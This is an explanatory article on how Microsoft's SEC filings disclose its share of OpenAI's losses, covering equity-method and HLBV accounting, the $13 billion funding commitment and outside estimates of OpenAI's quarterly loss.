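# What Microsoft's SEC filings show about OpenAI's losses and the $13 billion commitment

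## Why Microsoft reports part of OpenAI's losses

Microsoft owns a large minority stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Losses on that investment reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025), the filing that announced its results. By then Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion in funding it had promised OpenAI, as shown in a passage of its quarterly report reproduced in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

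OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange and therefore publishes no financial reports, according to heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI*. Microsoft's shares trade on Nasdaq, so it must file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It files a quarterly report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of its fiscal year (FY) and an annual report, the 10-K, after the fourth. Its fiscal year ends on 30 June, so July to September 2025 is the first quarter of FY2026. Auditors check the annual accounts in full, while the quarterly ones are labelled "unaudited". Because Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is big enough to affect its own profit, these filings include a share of OpenAI's results every three months.

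### How the investment grew

Microsoft first invested in 2019, putting $1 billion into OpenAI, a research organization with a new for-profit arm. It invested more in 2021 without announcing the amount. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it announced a further investment over several years, which press reports put at $10 billion. In the accounting policies of its FY2025 10-K, Microsoft reports a single total of $13 billion in funding commitments for its investment in OpenAI Global, LLC, the for-profit arm. Investors in that entity held rights to its profits up to a cap, rather than ordinary shares.

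That changed on 28 October 2025, when the two companies announced a new agreement and a recapitalization, which changed who owned OpenAI and on what terms. OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft put its holding at roughly 27 percent "on an as-converted diluted basis", meaning the share it would own if every interest in OpenAI, including those of employees and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, became ordinary shares. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it would have been 32.5 percent. Microsoft valued the holding at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for all of OpenAI.

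Under the agreement, OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032.

The September quarter closed four weeks before the recapitalization, so the $3.1 billion reflects the old structure. The recapitalization first appears in the report for the quarter to December, where it produced a large gain. Microsoft's percentage has kept shrinking as OpenAI has raised money from others, and is about 25 percent in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* for the year ended 30 June 2026.

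### The equity method

Companies generally use the equity method to account for a stake of this size. US accounting rules require it when an investor can significantly influence a company without controlling it. An investor with at least 20 percent of the votes is presumed to have that influence. The method is meant to make the investor's books reflect the profits and losses of the business it partly owns, even when no cash changes hands.

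Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 25 percent of a company. The investor records the stake at cost, so the carrying amount, the stake's value on the investor's balance sheet, starts at $100 million. In the first year the company loses $80 million. The investor reports a quarter of that, $20 million, as a loss on its own income statement and lowers the carrying amount to $80 million. In the second year the company earns $40 million, so the investor reports a $10 million profit and raises the carrying amount to $90 million.

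In the third year, the company loses $500 million. The investor's quarter share is $125 million, but only $90 million of its investment is left on the books. Ordinarily, it records a $90 million loss, stops at zero and tracks the remaining $35 million separately. If the company later returns to profit, the investor records nothing until its share of those profits has made up the $35 million. Losses stop at zero because a shareholder can ordinarily lose only what it put in. But if the investor has guaranteed the company's debts or committed itself to further funding, it must keep recording losses past zero. With a binding promise of another $30 million, the investor in the example would record a $120 million loss in the third year.

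The investor pays cash when it funds its stake and records these losses on its income statement later, so no money leaves the investor when it books them.

The stop at zero could have mattered in practice for Microsoft. Its *Form 10-Q* for the quarter ended 31 December 2025 gives a combined carrying amount of $6.0 billion for all its equity-method investments on 30 June 2025. Over the next three months, Microsoft's charge for OpenAI was $4.1 billion before tax. Ignoring any money Microsoft paid in and any gains elsewhere during those months, that left about $2 billion. Without the recapitalization, another similar quarterly charge could have brought the carrying amount close to zero, and the unpaid part of the funding commitment would then have begun to affect how much more loss Microsoft had to record. Instead, the recapitalization gain rebuilt the balance, which reached $11.5 billion by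 the end of December.

### Two other treatments

Under the equity method, Microsoft reports its share of OpenAI's result as a single net amount in "other income (expense), net", a line below operating income. If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it would have to consolidate it, which means adding all of OpenAI's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own, line by line, and then deducting the other owners' share of the result. OpenAI's losses would then reduce Microsoft's operating income. Sales of cloud services from one company to the other would be removed from the accounts, since a group does not count trade with itself as revenue. Because Microsoft uses the equity method, its operating income of $38.0 billion for the September 2025 quarter, up 24 percent, excluded OpenAI's losses. Other income (expense) for the quarter was an expense of $3.7 billion, but would have been income of $0.4 billion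 without OpenAI.

An investor usually consolidates a company when it owns a majority of it, but US rules have a further test for a "variable interest entity", roughly a company whose voting shares are a poor guide to who controls it or bears its risks. An investor must consolidate such an entity if it is the "primary beneficiary", meaning that it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance and an exposure to its losses or benefits that could be significant. Microsoft states in its accounting policy that it is not the primary beneficiary of any such entity in which it has invested, but it gives no separate reasoning there for OpenAI. Microsoft has paid in more than $11 billion, so its exposure is almost certainly significant, and its conclusion presumably rests on a lack of power over OpenAI. OpenAI has its own board and management, and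 they decide what it builds and how it raises money.

The remaining possibility is fair value, under which the balance sheet would show what the stake is worth and Microsoft would record each change in that worth as a gain or loss. Microsoft generally uses fair value for shares with a readily determinable price, which OpenAI's shares lack. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that its holding was worth about $135 billion, but at the end of that December all of its equity-method stakes together had a carrying amount of $11.5 billion. Fair-value accounting would have produced large gains over the years in which Microsoft was reporting losses on OpenAI. Those losses reflect OpenAI's spending in excess of its income, so Microsoft can report them even while the market price of its stake rises.

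### Hypothetical liquidation at book value

Microsoft calculates its share of OpenAI's losses using a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value (HLBV), rather than taking a fixed percentage of each loss, as in the 25 percent example above. In its December 2025 10-Q, Microsoft explains that it uses HLBV "because our liquidation rights and priorities differ from our underlying ownership interest". If OpenAI closed and paid out what it had, Microsoft would not simply collect 27 percent.

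HLBV is based on that imagined closure. At the end of each period, the investor calculates what it would receive if the company turned its net assets (assets minus debts) into cash at book value and paid the owners in their contractual order. The change from the previous period, adjusted for any money the investor has put in or taken out, is its profit or loss for the period. Nobody expects the liquidation to happen, and the price at which OpenAI sells new shares does not directly enter the calculation.

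An invented case shows how far this can depart from a percentage. It has to be invented because Microsoft's filings do not set out the real liquidation terms. An investor holds 30 percent of a company and, on liquidation, would receive either $4 billion or 30 percent of net assets, whichever is greater, ahead of the other owners. It cannot receive more than there is. With net assets of *N* billion dollars, its claim is therefore

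min(*N*, max(4, 0.3 × *N*)).

The company starts with net assets of $10 billion, loses $3 billion, and then loses another $5 billion. After that, other investors put in $10 billion on terms that don't change the first investor's percentage or priority.

| Event | Net assets | 30% of net assets | Investor's claim | Investor records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10bn | $3.0bn | $4bn | – |
| Company loses $3bn | $7bn | $2.1bn | $4bn | nothing |
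| Company loses $5bn | $2bn | $0.6bn | $2bn | $2bn loss |
| Others invest $10bn | $12bn | $3.6bn | $4bn | $2bn gain |

The investor records none of the first loss because the other owners absorb it, whereas a plain 30 percent share would have been $0.9 billion. It records $2 billion of the next loss, more than the $1.5 billion its percentage would suggest, because the company no longer has enough to cover the protected $4 billion. In the last step, the investor records a gain even though the company has earned nothing, because the new investors' money would now help cover the investor's claim.

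The investor's share of one more dollar of loss therefore depends on the company's net assets. Above about $13.3 billion, where 30 percent of net assets is worth more than the guaranteed $4 billion, the investor bears 30 cents. Between $13.3 billion and $4 billion it bears nothing, and below $4 billion it bears the whole dollar. Microsoft's actual terms may be very different, but the investor's share of losses can change at similar thresholds under any arrangement in which the order of payment differs from the ownership percentages.

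It is less clear how long Microsoft has used HLBV for OpenAI. Microsoft does not mention the method in the investment policy of its FY2025 10-K, where it states only that the equity method applies, or in that report's note on other income. The passage from the September 2025 10-Q that Windows Central reproduced adds that Microsoft recognizes its "share of OpenAI's income or loss" in other income, but it does not mention HLBV either. A reader of those passages in October 2025 could reasonably have assumed that Microsoft's share was a plain percentage. The explanation in the December report may describe a long-standing practice for the first time, or a method adopted with the new structure. A long-standing practice is plausible because the old profit caps would also have made an investor's claim differ from its percentage share, but Microsoft's wording does not settle the question.

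### Timing and tax

The $3.1 billion may also reflect OpenAI's results from an earlier period, because Microsoft allows itself to record equity-method investments "on a lag of up to three months" when it cannot get sufficient financial information in time. With a full three-month lag, a charge in Microsoft's accounts for July to September would reflect OpenAI's results from April to June. The policy covers equity-method investments in general, and Microsoft does not specify there whether it applies a lag to OpenAI. The FY2025 investment policy did not include the sentence about a lag.

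Microsoft makes an exception for events during the lag that have a material effect on its accounts, and recognizes them in the period in which they occur. The October 2025 recapitalization would qualify, and Microsoft booked the resulting gain in the December quarter. If OpenAI's ordinary results arrive late, a single quarter's figure can combine an event from that quarter with operating losses from the previous one.

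Tax also reduces the effect of OpenAI's losses on Microsoft's net income, because a loss on an investment lowers the profit on which Microsoft calculates its tax expense. According to the slides attached to the 8-K, losses from OpenAI in the September 2025 quarter reduced Microsoft's other income by $4,061 million before tax and its net income by $3,086 million after tax. The difference of $975 million is 24 percent of the pre-tax loss. The percentage was the same in the September 2024 quarter, when the loss was $688 million before tax and $523 million after. Gains increase tax expense. In its report for the quarter ended 31 March 2026, Microsoft attributed part of a rise in its tax rate to deferred tax (an expense recorded now for tax due later) on the gain from the recapitalization.

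The headline number in October 2025 was the after-tax charge, because Microsoft's press release explained the effect on net income and earnings per share. Earnings were $3.72 per share and would have been 41 cents higher without the OpenAI losses. The tax relief belongs to Microsoft and doesn't affect how much OpenAI lost, so the $4.1 billion pre-tax charge is the relevant one for comparison with OpenAI's own results.

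## Finding the losses and the $13 billion commitment in the filings

Microsoft's income statement has no separate line for OpenAI. Readers have to look for the $4.1 billion and $3.1 billion charges for the September 2025 quarter in the notes to the statement, management's discussion of the results or a table in the earnings release. The funding commitment is in a different note.

### Where to look

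Microsoft's 10-Qs for December 2025 and March 2026 have the same layout. In both, the paragraph on OpenAI is on page 9, in the investments passage of Note 1, which covers accounting policies. It includes Microsoft's as-converted stake, the accounting method, the total commitment and the amount funded so far. Windows Central found a shorter version on page 9 of the September 2025 report.

Note 3 has a table that splits other income into six components. A sentence below the table gives the pre-tax gain or loss on OpenAI, rounded to the nearest $100 million. Most of the OpenAI result is in the component called "Other, net", rather than in "net recognized gains (losses) on investments", where a reader might expect it. Note 4 lists the balance-sheet value of Microsoft's investments, but it gives a single carrying amount for all equity-method investments and no separate amount for OpenAI.

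The after-tax effect is in management's discussion, which follows the notes as Item 2 of the 10-Q. For the September 2025 quarter, the same discussion is on the performance page of Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*.

The non-GAAP table in the press release shows OpenAI's after-tax effect on Microsoft's profit to the nearest million dollars. GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles, the rules for official accounts, and Microsoft's non-GAAP result is its profit without the effect of OpenAI. In the release of 29 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) started from reported net income of $27,747 million, added back $3,086 million for OpenAI and arrived at $30,833 million. The table shows the adjustment to profit, so a loss on OpenAI appears as a positive number and a gain appears in brackets. Net income grew 12 percent as reported and 22 percent without OpenAI. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*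 release of 28 October 2026 gives the same $3,086 million as the year-earlier figure, so the company had not revised it.

### From "including OpenAI" to a named loss

Microsoft's earlier reports disclosed much less. The financial-data company Calcbench searched Microsoft's past filings for other OpenAI losses, and its *Microsoft and Its OpenAI Losses* says that Microsoft did not mention any before FY2025. In the report for July to September 2024, Microsoft recorded a $683 million expense under "Other, net" and explained that this primarily reflected losses on equity-method investments, "including OpenAI".

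As Calcbench points out, "primarily" could have meant 51 percent of the expense or nearly all of it. A year later, Microsoft included the OpenAI loss for the 2024 quarter as a comparison figure in its September 2025 results. The loss was $688 million, slightly more than the whole expense line.

By the summer of 2025, Microsoft had named OpenAI in several places but had not given a loss. The FY2025 10-K, filed that July, included the $13 billion commitment, described Microsoft as "a major investor in OpenAI" and mentioned "reciprocal revenue-sharing arrangements" between the two companies. The loss, the percentage stake and the amount already funded all became public within a few days at the end of October 2025.

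Calcbench's explanation for the change is that the losses had become too big to leave unnamed. That is consistent with the OpenAI loss growing from 2 percent of Microsoft's net income in the September 2024 quarter to 11 percent a year later. Microsoft's stated reason was that the adjusted results help investors understand its performance. SEC rules also require a company that publishes an adjusted profit to show how it calculated that figure from the official one, so once Microsoft wanted to present its profit without OpenAI, it had to publish the amount it was leaving out.

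The loss was even harder to spot in the cash flow statement, which starts from net income and adds back expenses that used no cash, including equity-method losses. In the October 2025 release, Microsoft added back $13,061 million for the September quarter under "Depreciation, amortization, and other". In the December 10-Q, Microsoft recast some earlier cash flow figures to match a new presentation. Subtracting the December quarter from the six-month total in that filing leaves $8,147 million for the same item in the September quarter. Microsoft had moved the other $4,914 million to the line for losses and gains on investments. That amount is within $10 million of the September quarter's "Other, net" expense, so the October release almost certainly included the OpenAI loss in "Depreciation, amortization, and other".

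Olga Usvyatsky and Francine McKenna, who write newsletters on accounting and corporate governance, welcomed the new detail in the October disclosures but called it "very selective" in *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI, but disclosures still fall far short* (2025). Their main example is the revenue-sharing arrangement, whose terms Microsoft did not explain. They also noticed that the "reciprocal" arrangements of the 10-K had become a "revenue share agreement" in the October announcement, and could not tell whether the new wording had any legal significance. The omission also matters for understanding the losses, because Microsoft's share of OpenAI's net result does not show how much money passes between the two companies under their commercial contracts, or in which direction.

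### The losses up to September 2025

Microsoft has since put figures on the two full years before the September 2025 quarter.

| Period | Loss before tax | Loss after tax | Effect on earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 (July 2023 to June 2024) | $1,482m | $1,126m | – |
| FY2025 (July 2024 to June 2025) | $4,763m | $3,620m | – |
| July to September 2024 (part of FY2025) | $688m | $523m | $0.07 |
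| July to September 2025 | $4,061m | $3,086m | $0.41 |

The tax effect is 24 percent in both full years, as in the two quarters, so a reader with only the after-tax figure from a press release can divide it by 0.76 to get the pre-tax figure.

The $4.1 billion can also be derived from the December 2025 10-Q, which is a useful check because Microsoft does not state it there. In Note 3, the company gives a net gain on OpenAI of $10.0 billion for the three months to December and $5.9 billion for the six months. The six months include the September quarter, so that quarter's result was

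$5.9 billion − $10.0 billion = −$4.1 billion.

Both inputs are rounded, so the subtraction only shows that the loss was between $4.0 billion and $4.2 billion. The same method works on the prior-year comparison figures. Microsoft lost $1.9 billion in the six months to December 2024 and $1.2 billion in the last three of those months. That leaves $0.7 billion for the September 2024 quarter, in line with the $688 million in the table.

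These half-year figures also show how quickly the losses grew. If Microsoft lost $1.9 billion in the first half of FY2025 and $4.8 billion over the whole year, it lost about $2.9 billion in the second half. It then lost $4.1 billion in a single quarter.

### The $4.7 billion "Other, net" expense

Just before the October 2025 results, Microsoft's FY2025 10-K drew criticism for a $4.7 billion expense recorded under "Other, net" without a breakdown. The Wall Street Journal reported on the expense, followed by Tom's Hardware in *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*. Microsoft had disclosed only that most of the amount came from losses on equity-method investments. According to Tom's Hardware, so little detail meant investors could not tell whether the company was "quietly losing billions" on OpenAI.

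The OpenAI loss for FY2025 was $4,763 million, about the same as the whole "Other, net" line. The other items in that line must have roughly cancelled each other out, or else a small part of the OpenAI loss was in another component.

Microsoft named OpenAI in the filing's accounting policies and its description of the business, although Tom's Hardware wrote that the filing never mentions OpenAI by name. Microsoft did leave out the size of the loss. The complaint that it did not classify OpenAI as a related party is stronger. US accounting rules count a company's equity-method investees among its related parties and require it to disclose material transactions with them, and OpenAI was a large customer of Azure.

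In hindsight, a reader in the summer of 2025 who took the whole $4.7 billion as the OpenAI loss would have been right to within a few percent. The same method would have overstated the loss by about a fifth in the next quarter, July to September 2025, when the "Other, net" expense was $4.9 billion and the OpenAI loss was $4.1 billion. The $4.9 billion comes from subtracting the December quarter from the six-month figure in Note 3. Microsoft does not itemize the other $0.9 billion. The critics were therefore right to want a figure labeled as the OpenAI loss, even though the $4.7 billion happened to be close.

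Tom's Hardware also questioned why Microsoft's equity-method investments had a combined carrying amount of about $6 billion in June 2025, the same as a year earlier, when the company had promised OpenAI more than twice that. It suggested that either OpenAI's losses had wiped out the carrying amount or Microsoft had not yet recognized much of the promised money as invested.

Later figures make the first explanation unlikely. The balance-sheet line for "equity and other investments" fell by $3.9 billion between June and September 2025, close to the OpenAI loss for the quarter. It could hardly have fallen that much if the OpenAI stake had already been at zero. The second explanation is not much more likely, because Microsoft had funded 89 percent of the commitment by September. The balance would also have stayed flat if Microsoft put in about as much new money during FY2025 as it recorded in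 losses. That would be about $4.8 billion, provided its other equity-method stakes changed little.

### The $13 billion commitment

Until October 2025, Microsoft disclosed only the total of its funding commitment to OpenAI, the $13 billion it had promised. Usvyatsky and McKenna say the September 2025 10-Q was the first filing to separate that total from the amount actually funded, which was $11.6 billion. They stress that the accounts reflect the funding, not the commitment. Neither number is on the balance sheet, though, because the carrying amount is what remains after losses.

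The funded amount has barely changed since. It was $11.7 billion at the end of December 2025, $11.8 billion at the end of March 2026 (reported in Microsoft's next 10-Q), and $11.9 billion by June 2026, leaving $1.1 billion unfunded. A later balance should appear in Note 1 of the 10-Q for the quarter ended 30 September 2026. The commitment stayed at $13 billion through the recapitalization, even though OpenAI was raising far larger sums from other investors.

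Microsoft does not define "funded" in the OpenAI paragraph, and the word could mean cash or credits that OpenAI spends on Azure. Calcbench describes the investment as consisting primarily of cloud computing resources, but cites no filing for this. The cash flow statement doesn't settle the question because it combines all purchases of investments in one line, $17.7 billion in the September 2025 quarter, and most of what Microsoft buys in an ordinary quarter is government bonds and similar securities. The slow rise in the funded amount, about $100 million a quarter, fits equally well with a balance of credits that OpenAI draws down as it uses them or with small scheduled payments.

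Funding OpenAI with cloud credits normally costs Microsoft less than giving it the same amount in cash, because Microsoft spends less to provide the service than it charges.

Microsoft doesn't give the dates of its payments either. Usvyatsky and McKenna calculate that a holding worth $135 billion is more than ten times the $11.6 billion funded. They add that the timing matters if Microsoft invested the money in stages. A tenfold gain is a much lower annual return if the money was invested six years ago than if most of it was invested in the last two years.

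Some reports, including one from Tom's Hardware, give the commitment as $13.75 billion. Tom's Hardware does not explain the number, but the extra $750 million may be the amount that Microsoft reportedly put into OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. The filings don't support the higher figure. Microsoft was still reporting total commitments of $13 billion a year after that round, so either the $750 million was already part of the total or Microsoft does not count it as a commitment. For calculations based on the filings, $13 billion is the number to use.

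### Losses compared with funding

With both sets of figures in hand, it is possible to ask how much of the money Microsoft had already recorded as lost. The pre-tax losses from July 2023 to September 2025 are

$1.482 billion + $4.763 billion + $4.061 billion = $10.3 billion.

That is 89 percent of the $11.6 billion Microsoft had funded by the end of the period, a difference of $1.3 billion. Microsoft does not publish this comparison, and the $1.3 billion is only a rough estimate of the remaining book value of its OpenAI investment.

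The biggest gap in the calculation is that the loss figures begin in July 2023, but Microsoft first invested in 2019. Any losses from those first four years would bring the remainder below $1.3 billion. The losses are also net figures, so if OpenAI's earlier fundraising produced gains for Microsoft under the liquidation method, Microsoft has already subtracted them, and its share of OpenAI's operating losses was larger than the figure in the table. The calculation also assumes that Microsoft recorded every funded dollar as a dollar of investment, which is less certain for cloud credits than for cash.

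The balance sheet provides a partial check. After the September 2025 charge, all of Microsoft's equity-method investments had a combined carrying amount of about $1.9 billion. If OpenAI accounted for $1.3 billion of that, the other stakes accounted for $0.6 billion, which is possible. But Microsoft gives no breakdown, and new funding during the quarter would have raised the balance, so the check can only rule out a large error.

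The comparison has to use pre-tax losses because tax relief does not restore the carrying amount of the stake. After-tax losses for the same period were $7.8 billion, and subtracting that from the funding would overstate the remaining investment by about $2.5 billion.

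## Estimating OpenAI's own loss from Microsoft's charge

If an investor records a fixed percentage of a company's losses, dividing the investor's charge by that percentage gives the company's total loss. Within days of Microsoft's October 2025 results, journalists and analysts used this method to estimate that OpenAI had lost between $11.5 billion and somewhat more than $12 billion from July to September. Those estimates for a single quarter exceeded the loss OpenAI had forecast for the whole year. It had told investors that summer to expect a loss of $9 billion, according to documents described by Fortune (2025).

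### The two published estimates

The technology news site The Register divided Microsoft's after-tax charge by its 27 percent stake:

$3.1 billion ÷ 0.27 = $11.5 billion.

heise online, which repeated the calculation, reports that The Register also asked Microsoft which period the charge covered. Microsoft confirmed that it related to the fiscal year that had begun on 1 July. The estimate soon reached politics, when Senator Elizabeth Warren cited it in a letter asking OpenAI about its financing.

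Firoz Valliji, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, used the $4.1 billion pre-tax charge and a 32.5 percent stake to estimate OpenAI's loss. The Wall Street Journal reported the estimate. Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* puts it at about $12 billion, while Osipov's *Record loss* says the net loss could have exceeded $12 billion.

With two possible charges and two possible stakes, there are four answers. Using Microsoft's exact figures, they are:

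| Microsoft's charge | Divided by 27% | Divided by 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3,086m after tax | $11.4bn | $9.5bn |
| $4,061m before tax | $15.0bn | $12.5bn |

Rounding the pre-tax charge to $4.1 billion raises the bottom row to $15.2 billion and $12.6 billion.

The pre-tax charge is the right one to use, since the tax relief is Microsoft's and not OpenAI's.

The 32.5 percent stake is the better choice of the two, though it is less certain. The 27 percent figure describes Microsoft's holding after the recapitalization of 28 October, four weeks after the quarter ended. Microsoft described 32.5 percent as its stake "excluding the impact of OpenAI's recent funding rounds", but did not say that it held this much on 30 September or when those rounds had diluted its holding. If some of the dilution came before or during the quarter, the stake was between the two percentages. At 30 percent, for example,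 the estimate would be $13.5 billion.

Microsoft had not disclosed its percentage stake in OpenAI before October 2025, according to the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry. Red Hot Cyber's *OpenAI may have lost $12 billion in its latest fiscal quarter* (2025) is therefore probably wrong to trace the 32.5 percent to an earlier quarterly report, which would have made the figure safer to use for the September quarter.

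The Register's result was close to Valliji's partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled out. Using the after-tax charge lowered its estimate by 24 percent, and using the smaller stake raised it by 20 percent, which left it about 9 percent below the $12.5 billion in the table.

### What Amy Hood told analysts

The $4.1 billion charge was almost three times the average charge in the two previous quarters. On the earnings call of 29 October, Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS said that such a large figure "mustn't just be your share of the OpenAI losses". He asked what else the charge included, what to expect in later quarters and whether Microsoft had changed its accounting.

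Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that the new agreement with OpenAI had not affected the number. She said the increase was "all due to our percentage of losses" under the equity method, and that the charge reflected only OpenAI's increased losses (Microsoft transcript, 2025). She did not address the question about later quarters, but earlier in the call she had warned that OpenAI's conversion would make other income more volatile and said that Microsoft would exclude OpenAI from its forecasts for that line.

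Hood's answer rules out several explanations for the jump, including a write-down of the stake and an early effect of the recapitalization. It also gives some support for the division, since "our percentage" sounds like a fixed share, but she did not say what the percentage was.

Under HLBV, the liquidation-based method in Microsoft's December 2025 report, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's loss need not be 32.5 percent and can change from quarter to quarter. OpenAI's total loss for the September quarter would be $8.1 billion if Microsoft bore half of it and $20.3 billion if Microsoft bore a fifth.

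The written policy is more precise than Hood's spoken answer to an unscripted question, but it came three months later and may not apply to the September charge. Her phrase could describe either HLBV or a plain percentage. OpenAI's own results are a better test of which method Microsoft used.

### Three measures of OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $4.3 billion, 16 percent more than in all of 2024, according to disclosures to shareholders reported in The Information's *OpenAI's First Half Results*. Press reports put its loss over those six months at $2.5 billion, $7.8 billion or $13.5 billion, depending on what they were measuring.

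The $7.8 billion, from DIGITIMES's *OpenAI posts US$7.8b operating loss despite US$4.3b revenue in 1H25*, is the operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue. Revenue was $4.3 billion, so those costs were about $12.1 billion, including $6.7 billion for research and development.

The $2.5 billion is cash burn, the amount by which OpenAI's cash payments exceeded its cash receipts. It is smaller than the operating loss because some costs are never paid in cash or have not been paid yet. Employee stock compensation, for example, also cost $2.5 billion, according to the technology writer Ed Zitron in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*. Unpaid bills, prepaid subscriptions and any cloud services covered by investors' credits could account for much of the remaining gap. A Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2025) describes the $2.5 billion cash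 burn as what OpenAI "spent", which cannot be right because research and development alone cost $6.7 billion.

The $13.5 billion is the net loss, which also includes gains and losses from outside the company's operations. More than half of it came from remeasuring "convertible interest rights", according to *OpenAI Burns $2.5B Cash, Seeks $30B More After Massive Half-Year Loss* (2025), an article on the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

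Asianet Newsable, drawing on the Financial Times, explains that before the recapitalization, investors in OpenAI held these rights instead of conventional shares. US accounting rules treated the rights as liabilities, or amounts that OpenAI owed, and required OpenAI to revalue them as the company became more valuable. If an investor paid $1 billion for such a right and its value then doubled, the company would have a $2 billion liability and record a $1 billion loss, even though it had paid nothing and its business was worth more.

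A net loss can therefore grow because investors have become more optimistic, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a company is running out of money. OpenAI held about $17.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail. If the $12.5 billion loss estimated for the next quarter had all been cash burn, it would have used up about 70 percent of those holdings.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

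In June 2026, Zitron published much fuller figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified them. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*.

| | January to June 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.3bn | $13.07bn |
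| Operating loss | $7.8bn | $20.92bn |
| Loss from revaluing investors' rights | more than half of the net loss | $41.55bn |
| Net loss | $13.5bn | $60.35bn |

The annual revaluation figure also covers warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price.

Most headlines gave the 2025 loss as $38.5 billion. That is the share of the $60.35 billion loss attributable to OpenAI itself, after deducting $17.87 billion for "noncontrolling members capital" and $3.95 billion for "redeemable noncontrolling interests". In consolidated accounts, such deductions normally divide a loss among owners without changing its total, although Zitron describes them as removing costs. Dividing Microsoft's charge by its stake gives an estimate of the total loss, so the annual figure to compare it with is $60.35 billion.

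A source told the Financial Times that the revaluation had produced a charge of roughly $30 billion, less than the $41.55 billion in the accounts. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's loss was $8 billion excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items. The $30 billion figure may leave out the part of the charge that fell to other owners, since it is close to the difference between that $8 billion and the $38.5 billion loss.

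The $8 billion also makes OpenAI's forecast from the previous summer look more accurate. The company had expected to spend $22 billion against $13 billion of sales, and had set a cash-burn target of $8.5 billion. These measures differ, but all exclude most of what turned a loss of this size into a net loss of $60 billion.

### Testing the estimate

The audited accounts show that the $12.5 billion cannot be OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter. Microsoft recorded losses on OpenAI of about $2.9 billion from January to June 2025 and $4.1 billion from July to September. Dividing the combined charge by 32.5 percent gives

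$6.9 billion ÷ 0.325 = $21.3 billion.

This is more than OpenAI's operating loss for the entire year, even though it excludes the last three months. A smaller stake would widen the gap. Microsoft must therefore have borne more than 32.5 percent of the operating losses, or its charge included part of the revaluation losses, or both.

The revaluation is a plausible explanation because the equity method starts from an investee's net result, but Microsoft's charge does not appear to be a simple 32.5 percent of the net loss either. For the first half of 2025, dividing the charge by 32.5 percent gives $8.8 billion, about a third less than the reported net loss of $13.5 billion. The charge was 21 percent of that net loss and 37 percent of the operating loss. HLBV could produce such ratios, especially if the liquidation terms treated Microsoft's rights differently from those of later investors, but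 neither company has published enough to check whether it did.

A reporting lag would complicate the comparison further. If Microsoft records OpenAI's results three months late, the longest delay its policy allows, the $4.1 billion reflects OpenAI's loss from April to June. If Microsoft's share was 32.5 percent, $12.5 billion of OpenAI's $13.5 billion first-half net loss would have come in those three months, and only $1 billion from January to March. That would require most of the revaluation loss to fall between April and June, and probably a revaluation gain or some other large income in the previous quarter. A full three-month lag is therefore hard to reconcile with a simple 32.5 percent share.

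Writing soon after Microsoft's results, Zitron treated the $12 billion as a disclosed fact and called it "actual, real accounting". Microsoft's filing contains the $4.1 billion charge, but the $12 billion is an outside estimate, made by dividing that charge by Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Zitron then added $3.3 billion of estimated revenue and concluded that OpenAI's operations had cost more than $15 billion in the quarter. He found this hard to reconcile with the reported spending for the first half, and he was right to be suspicious. His calculation assumes that the whole loss came from operations. The accounts he later obtained put costs for all of 2025 at $34 billion, with about $22 billion of that in the second half. If OpenAI had spent $15 billion between July and September, only about $7 billion would be left for the last quarter, a drop of more than half.

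The accounts give a better idea of OpenAI's operating losses at the time. Subtracting the first-half operating loss from the full-year figure leaves $13.1 billion for July to December, an average of about $6.6 billion a quarter. The September quarter's loss may have been above or below that average, and the first-half figure comes from a separate disclosure that OpenAI may have prepared on a slightly different basis. Even so, the quarter's operating loss was probably closer to half of the $12.5 billion than to all of it. OpenAI's net loss for the quarter, which includes revaluation, could easily have reached $12.5 billion, but no published figure confirms it.

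### How investors reacted

Microsoft's shares fell almost 4 percent in late trading on 29 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock falls on AI spending concerns* (2025), which links the fall to both OpenAI and Microsoft's plans for more capital spending. Revenue of $77.7 billion beat the forecast of $75.3 billion, and earnings of $3.72 per share beat the forecast of $3.67 even after the OpenAI loss.

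Investors had other reasons to sell. Microsoft's capital expenditure had risen 74 percent in a year to $34.9 billion, according to Parameter, and Hood said it would grow faster in FY2026 than in FY2025. She also expected Microsoft to remain short of computing capacity until at least the end of June 2026, and forecast that Azure's growth would slow from 39 percent to about 37 percent, excluding currency effects. Azure also had an outage that day. It is impossible to tell from a single fall in the share price how much each of these contributed.

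The accounting charge does not seem to have been the analysts' main concern. Of the first six analysts to speak on the call, only Keirstead asked about it. Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked whether the spending on AI was a bubble. Brent Thill of Jefferies raised Microsoft's dependence on a few large contracts, and Mark Murphy of JP Morgan asked whether AI companies could honor commitments worth 20 times their current revenue. Murphy did not name OpenAI in that question, but OpenAI had just agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times its revenue for 2025.

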